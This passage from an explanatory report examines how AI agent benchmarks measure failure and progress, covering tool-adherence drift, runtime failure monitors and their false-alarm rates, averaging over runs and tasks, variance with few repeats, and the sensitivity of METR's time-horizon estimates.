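| DeepSeek | 25 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | gave up |
| GLM | 26 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | gave up |
| GLM | 30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | ran out of calls |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | ran out of calls |
| Qwen | 30 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | ran out of calls |
| Qwen | – | no route left | – | – | irreversible wrong decision |

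A success rate scores all six agents the same, even though the first two needed only one more call and the last had committed permanently to the wrong plan.

Of the 99 failed runs across all 25 tasks, 95 ran out of calls, two gave up while the goal was still reachable, and two made an irreversible error. The 95 runs ended a median of three calls from the goal, and 47 of them were within two calls. Many of these might have succeeded with a slightly higher limit, although the program measures distance along the best route, which the agent may not have found.

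Progress still depends on the length of the task. A run missing one call scores 0.75 when the shortest route has four calls and 0.95 when it has 20, so it helps to report the number of missing calls as well. Averaging progress over failures is also a poor way to compare agents, because they fail on different tasks. Claude, the most successful of the five models, had the lowest average (0.52), and GLM, the least successful, had almost the highest (0.83). Claude's three failures were all on one task, while GLM's 31 came from 14 tasks, including many that Claude solved.

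### Lee's comparison of successful and failed runs

Comparing a model's failures with its own successes on the same task avoids this problem. Lee did so with the 515 model-task pairs in Toolathlon that had both outcomes in three runs. The measure is how closely the tools in a run match the consensus tools, those that more than half of the successful runs on that task used. If T is the set of tools in the run and K is the consensus set,

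adherence = |T ∩ K| / |T ∪ K|

The score is the number of tools in both the run and the consensus set, divided by the number in either. If the consensus set for the flight change is A, B, C and D, Run 1 scores 1.00. Run 2 scores 4/5 = 0.80 because it also uses E, and Run 3 scores 3/4 = 0.75 because it lacks D. Call order, repeated calls and arguments don't affect the score.

Lee built each consensus without runs from any model in the same family, so that no run helped set its own standard. This left 488 pairs. On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.077. The gap was 0.053 when Lee adjusted for run length, and 0.036 when Lee left out tools whose names match the task's application, such as Notion tools on a Notion task. Lee estimates that a difference of 0.060 corresponds to a 5.3-point difference in the chance of success.

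Lee measured the gap at five points in each run and found that it appeared late. Leaving out runs with fewer than four calls reduced the sample to 454 pairs.

| Share of the run completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in adherence | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The first three gaps could be due to chance. Lee also found that a call to a tool outside the consensus makes the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that capable agents often fail because they drift gradually from the usual solution, as each stray call makes another more likely, and not because of a single early mistake.

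### Does drift cause failure?

The model and the task are the same within each pair, so neither can explain the gap. Lee argues that the remaining differences come from random sampling, so the effect of drift on success is causal. But random sampling affects the whole run, not just adherence, and a misread instruction could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference of this kind could explain the result.

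The late gap may also be a result of failure. Runs 1 and 3 of the flight change are identical for three calls and differ only because Run 3 never changes the booking. Their adherence is equal until the last call, when a gap of 0.25 appears. The missing call is itself the failure, so it would be odd to say that low adherence caused it. The same could easily happen in Toolathlon. In Lee's example of the GitHub milestone, two of the three consensus tools write the output file and declare the task complete, which an agent normally does at the end. An agent that gets stuck earlier will miss both, whatever the reason.

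An agent may also turn to unusual tools because the usual ones have stopped working, or because it needs a web browser for several steps in a row. In either case, stray calls would tend to come in groups even if they did no harm. The grouping was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

The small early gaps don't rule out early mistakes, because a search with the wrong date uses the same tool as a correct one and adherence can't detect the difference. Comparing runs by percentage completed also lines up the wrong parts when the runs differ in length. In the milestone example, the mistake at step 6 came about 16% of the way through the failed run, but the successful run was already finishing at that step.

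Lee proposes restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence when they are 75% complete, and estimates that this would raise the success rate among those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee didn't restart any runs. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that each new run would match the adherence of successful runs, and that this would improve its chance of success as much as the correlation suggests.

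A restarted run is just another attempt. In the 515 pairs, the average success rate was 49.4%, because 267 pairs succeeded once in three runs and 248 succeeded twice. If the flagged runs were spread evenly across the pairs, restarting them would raise their success rate by about 4.5 points, roughly half of Lee's estimate.

The proposal also requires knowing a run's final length, which isn't available during the run. After 15 calls, a run is 75% complete if it will end at call 20, but only 30% complete if it will end at call 50. A real monitor would need to use a fixed call number or a prediction of the final length. It would also need enough earlier successes on the same task to establish the consensus tools. And it would have to work on tasks that the agent always or never solves, which Lee's estimate leaves out.

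As a better test, Lee suggests copying a run at the point where drift appears, letting one copy continue, and resetting the other or steering it back towards the usual tools. If the reset or steered copies succeeded more often, this would be good evidence that drift causes failure.

### Detecting a collapse while the agent is running

Khanal and colleagues look for a more dramatic failure, which they call a meltdown, in which an agent starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. Their detector measures how varied the last five tool calls are, using entropy:

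H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that use tool i. It reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

| Five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| search, search, search, search, search | 0 | no |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 | no |
| search, fetch, search, fetch, write | 1.52 | no |
| search, fetch, search, write, run | 1.92 | yes |
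| search, fetch, write, run, read | 2.32 | yes |

Five calls therefore exceed the threshold exactly when they use at least four different tools. The last row could be an agent working sensibly by finding instructions online, opening them, writing a program, running it and reading the output. An agent that repeats one search forever has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the most obvious kind of loop. The first five calls of Run 2, A C B E C, also exceed the threshold, and the run avoids a false alarm only because there is no earlier window to compare them with.

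The results fit this interpretation. On the longest tasks, the detector reported meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these models succeeded about 80% and 83% of the time. It reported none for several much weaker models. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. Their example of spiralling is repeated calls to one tool with slightly different arguments, but such calls lower the entropy.

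A simpler explanation is that stronger models use more varied tools because their work requires it. Showing that varied tool use is a fault would require comparing flagged and unflagged runs of the same model on the same task. The rates by model aren't enough, because they don't show how many of the failed runs were flagged. DeepSeek failed on about 20% of the longest tasks and the detector flagged 19% of its runs, but these could be mostly different runs.

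Pan and colleagues' monitor checks for repetition, loops and error messages, and can also query the agent several times at each step to compare its answers. In one run, an agent had to set a date in 2030 but clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years. It repeated the click at the next step, and the estimated risk of failure rose to 0.82. Later it cycled among the same three buttons for 14 steps.

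The monitor was trained on runs in which only the steps from the first uncorrected critical error onwards counted as failing. Counting every step of a failed run as failing worked much worse, because the early steps of failed runs often look just like those of successful runs. At the same risk threshold, monitors trained that way would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% for monitors trained on the located errors.

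When the threshold is set so that the monitor wrongly stops at most 20% of successful runs, it catches about 44% of failing runs after the error and before they end on their own. For an agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, that means stopping about 22 failing runs and up to 10 successful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a run costs and how often a restart succeeds.

Because the monitor checks after every step, it is also more likely to stop a good run if the run is long. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it stops about 10% of otherwise successful runs with 10 steps and 39% of those with 50. A threshold chosen on short runs would therefore stop too many long ones.

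## How should results be averaged over short and long runs?

To rank agents, a benchmark has to combine scores from runs and tasks of very different lengths. The weight it gives to the long ones can determine which agent ranks first.

### Averages over calls, runs and tasks

Suppose an agent gets 2 of 2 calls right in one run and 10 of 20 in another.

average over runs = (2/2 + 10/20) / 2 = 75%

average over calls = (2 + 10) / (2 + 20) = 55%

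The average over runs (macro averaging) estimates how accurate the agent is in a typical run, which matters to a customer with one request. The average over calls (micro averaging) estimates the chance that a call picked at random from the logs is right, which matters to whoever maintains the database that receives the calls. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms and finds that macro averaging is more common in its field, following the example of *Mind2Web* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on websites.

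If run i has nᵢ calls and accuracy aᵢ, the average over calls is Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ, so each run counts in proportion to its length. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer users' profiles from a stream of data, proves that averaging within each user first removes this weighting by length. For agents, the choice between the two averages matters most when failing runs are long, because a few of them can then supply most of the calls.

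Averaging over tasks can give a third result. In *DetourBench*, the efficiency of GLM's successful runs is 0.836 averaged over runs but 0.811 averaged over tasks. Qwen's efficiency falls from 0.806 to 0.793 and DeepSeek's from 0.803 to 0.789. In an average over successful runs, a task that the model solved three times counts three times as much as one it solved once. The lower task averages suggest that the models took more detours on the tasks they solved less often.

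Efficiency scores require a similar choice between an average of ratios and a ratio of totals. Suppose two agents each solve two tasks, one that requires 4 calls and one that requires 40.

| Agent | Calls on the 4-call task | Calls on the 40-call task | Average of ratios | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 44 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Y | 4 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Y is more efficient on a typical task, but X makes fewer calls in total. Someone who pays for every call should look at the ratio of totals, which depends mostly on the longer task.

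Other averages can give one task even more influence. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents make software run faster, takes the harmonic mean of its speedup ratios, with a minimum of 0.001 for each task. If an agent scores 1 on nine tasks and 0.001 on the tenth, its ordinary average is 0.90 but its harmonic mean is 0.01. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the score's weight. Limiting how much any single task could lower the score changed the rank of six of the eight submissions.

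### How the mix of lengths sets the ranking

Even if every task counts equally, a benchmark's designers decide how many are long. Suppose agent P is better on short tasks and agent Q on long ones.

| Agent | Short tasks | Long tasks | Overall, 80% short | Overall, 50% short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Q | 75% | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |

P leads by eight points on one benchmark and trails by 2.5 on the other, although neither agent has changed. The two agents tie when 57% of the tasks are short.

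Reporting results by length band shows this directly. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) grouped tasks by the length of their reference sequences and found accuracy gaps of 13 to 20 points between short and long tasks in all three of its domains. The comparison left out the middle band, which makes the gap look larger than splitting the tasks in half would.

The bands should be based on required length. If they are based on observed length, an agent that wastes calls moves its easy tasks into the long band, so the agents' results in that band cover different tasks. Fixing the boundaries before seeing any results also helps, since an evaluator could otherwise choose boundaries that favour a particular agent.

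A reader who knows what mix of work to expect can reweight the bands:

score = Σ wᵦpᵦ

where wᵦ is the share of expected tasks in band b and pᵦ is the agent's success rate there. An airline whose requests are 70% short would get 72% for P and 67.5% for Q. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that every agent needs results in every group that has weight. In one benchmark that Huang studied, the Llama agent had no runs on the visual web tasks, so a comparison of all four agents had to leave those tasks out.

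Huang also calculates how far the weights would have to move before the leader changes. For P to lose its lead on the first benchmark, the share of long tasks would have to rise from 20% to 43%. That is a large change, but it could easily happen at an airline that sends its simple requests to a web form.

Reweighting often makes scores less precise. Suppose the first benchmark has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, each run once. Giving the bands equal weight raises the standard error of Q's score from about 4.5 points to 6.1, because half the score now depends on 20 tasks. If the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 8 points, so Q's lead of 2.5 points is very weak evidence that Q is better.

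Huang found much the same on SWE-bench Verified after giving each of its 12 repositories equal weight. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points. But 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions were too close to rank under Huang's rule, which requires a lead of at least two points and an interval that excludes zero. After adjusting for the 45 comparisons, Huang couldn't establish the order of any pair.

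### Why more calls or repeats don't mean more independent evidence

Standard errors shrink as the number of observations grows, so it's tempting to count every call as one. But calls within a run share a context, and one misunderstanding can spoil many of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

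design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of calls per run and ρ is the correlation between the results of calls in the same run. With 100 runs of 20 calls each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 2,000 calls provide about as much information as 300 independent calls. More information is lost if the runs vary widely in length, because a few long runs supply most of the calls.

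This correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

Repeated runs of one task have a similar problem, since they share the task's difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each,

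variance of the average success rate = τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%.

| What the standard error assumes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 20 tasks are a sample of a larger set | 7.3 points |
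| The 400 runs are independent | 2.5 points |
| Only these 20 tasks matter | 2.0 points |

The figure in the second row is far too small for predicting success on new tasks and somewhat too large for describing these 20. Even the first row assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and as Milletarì and Kundu note, more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The mistake in the second row is common. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend a formula with this mistake in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, although they later give one with separate terms for tasks and runs. They rightly conclude from the later formula that, for a fixed number of runs, it is better to add tasks than to repeat them. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 400 runs give a standard error 68% lower when split into 100 tasks run 4 times each than into 10 tasks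 run 40 times each. Their data suggest a lower ratio, but the reduction is still 65% if the two variances are equal.

They also found that results on harder, longer tasks depended more on chance. On the two easier levels of GAIA, which take up to about ten steps, differences between questions accounted for 56% to 66% of the variance in GPT-4o's results. On the hardest level, which has no set number of steps, they accounted for 30%. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o got 6.6% right on average, so this is weak evidence that long tasks need more repeats.

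### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR groups its roughly 230 time-horizon tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and typically runs eight attempts at each task. To estimate uncertainty, it draws families at random with replacement, then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task in the same way. It fits the success curve to the sampled data and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval.

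METR also limits the influence of large families by weighting each task by 1/√(family size). A family of 16 tasks then has 16 × 1/4 = 4 times the weight of a family with one task. It would have 16 times the weight if every task counted equally, and the same weight if every family did. Dropping this rule changes METR's estimates by less than 10%.

A simpler method draws whole families and keeps everything in them. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), drawing again within each group is more conservative. METR's intervals may therefore be slightly too wide, because the differences between families' observed results already include some chance variation between attempts.

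If the mix of lengths is fixed, an evaluator can instead resample within each length band, keeping the number of tasks in each band the same. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) resampled this way within categories of game-development tasks. The agent with the highest score on its 77 tasks came first in only 32% of the resamples, but in the top three in 79%. This resampling accounts for the choice of tasks but not for differences between repeated runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

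All these methods need enough groups. *GYROval* reports a rule of thumb of about 50 groups, and with fewer, intervals tend to be too narrow. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), resampling individual tasks from that benchmark puts 13 models in the leading tier, but resampling whole repositories puts only 4 there. Accounting for tasks that share a repository would normally make models harder to separate, so the smaller tier may result more from having too few repositories than from better evidence.

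*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. Few benchmarks have that many long tasks, so an average over only the long tasks often has too little data for these intervals.

### What three repeats per task can show

Three runs are too few to estimate an agent's success rate on a single task precisely. An agent that succeeds in all three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, since an agent with that rate would do so about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The usual formula gives a standard error of zero in this case, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is exact.

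Across many tasks, three runs per task are more useful. Miller shows that if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each task K times instead of once multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + 2/K)/3. Three runs therefore reduce the standard error by 25%, and even unlimited runs would reduce it by only 42%. Three runs also allow an estimate of pass^3 for the whole benchmark, which a single run can't provide. But *DetourBench* correctly treats each model's 75 runs as evidence from 25 tasks, not as 75 independent samples.

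Three repeats are rarely enough to separate two similar agents. In the SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's best and worst scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. By the same calculation, three runs can detect differences of about 3.4 points or more. With 25 tasks of similar difficulty instead of 500, that threshold would rise to about 15 points.

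These figures cover only the chance variation between runs on the same tasks. Comparing the agents task by task helps reduce the variation that comes from differences between tasks, because a task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

### How METR's estimates depend on a few long tasks

A time horizon can still depend on the mix of tasks, even though it comes from a curve of success against length instead of a single average. METR's March 2026 analysis shows that the estimate for a strong model can depend heavily on a few long tasks and on the shape of the curve. METR focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

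| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the recorded task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model a better record shortens its horizon, which is odd. This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve flatter. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite, which has no tasks that take a person more than 30 hours, has too few long tasks to correct it.

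Public tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, almost all of it because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine. So a real improvement on a few tasks can add hours to the estimate.

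The recorded lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The size of the correction is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding as much error as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

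METR also tried other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In tests on families left out of the fitting, the most accurate curve had the same slope for every model. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally stay within its published intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so the 12-hour estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low.
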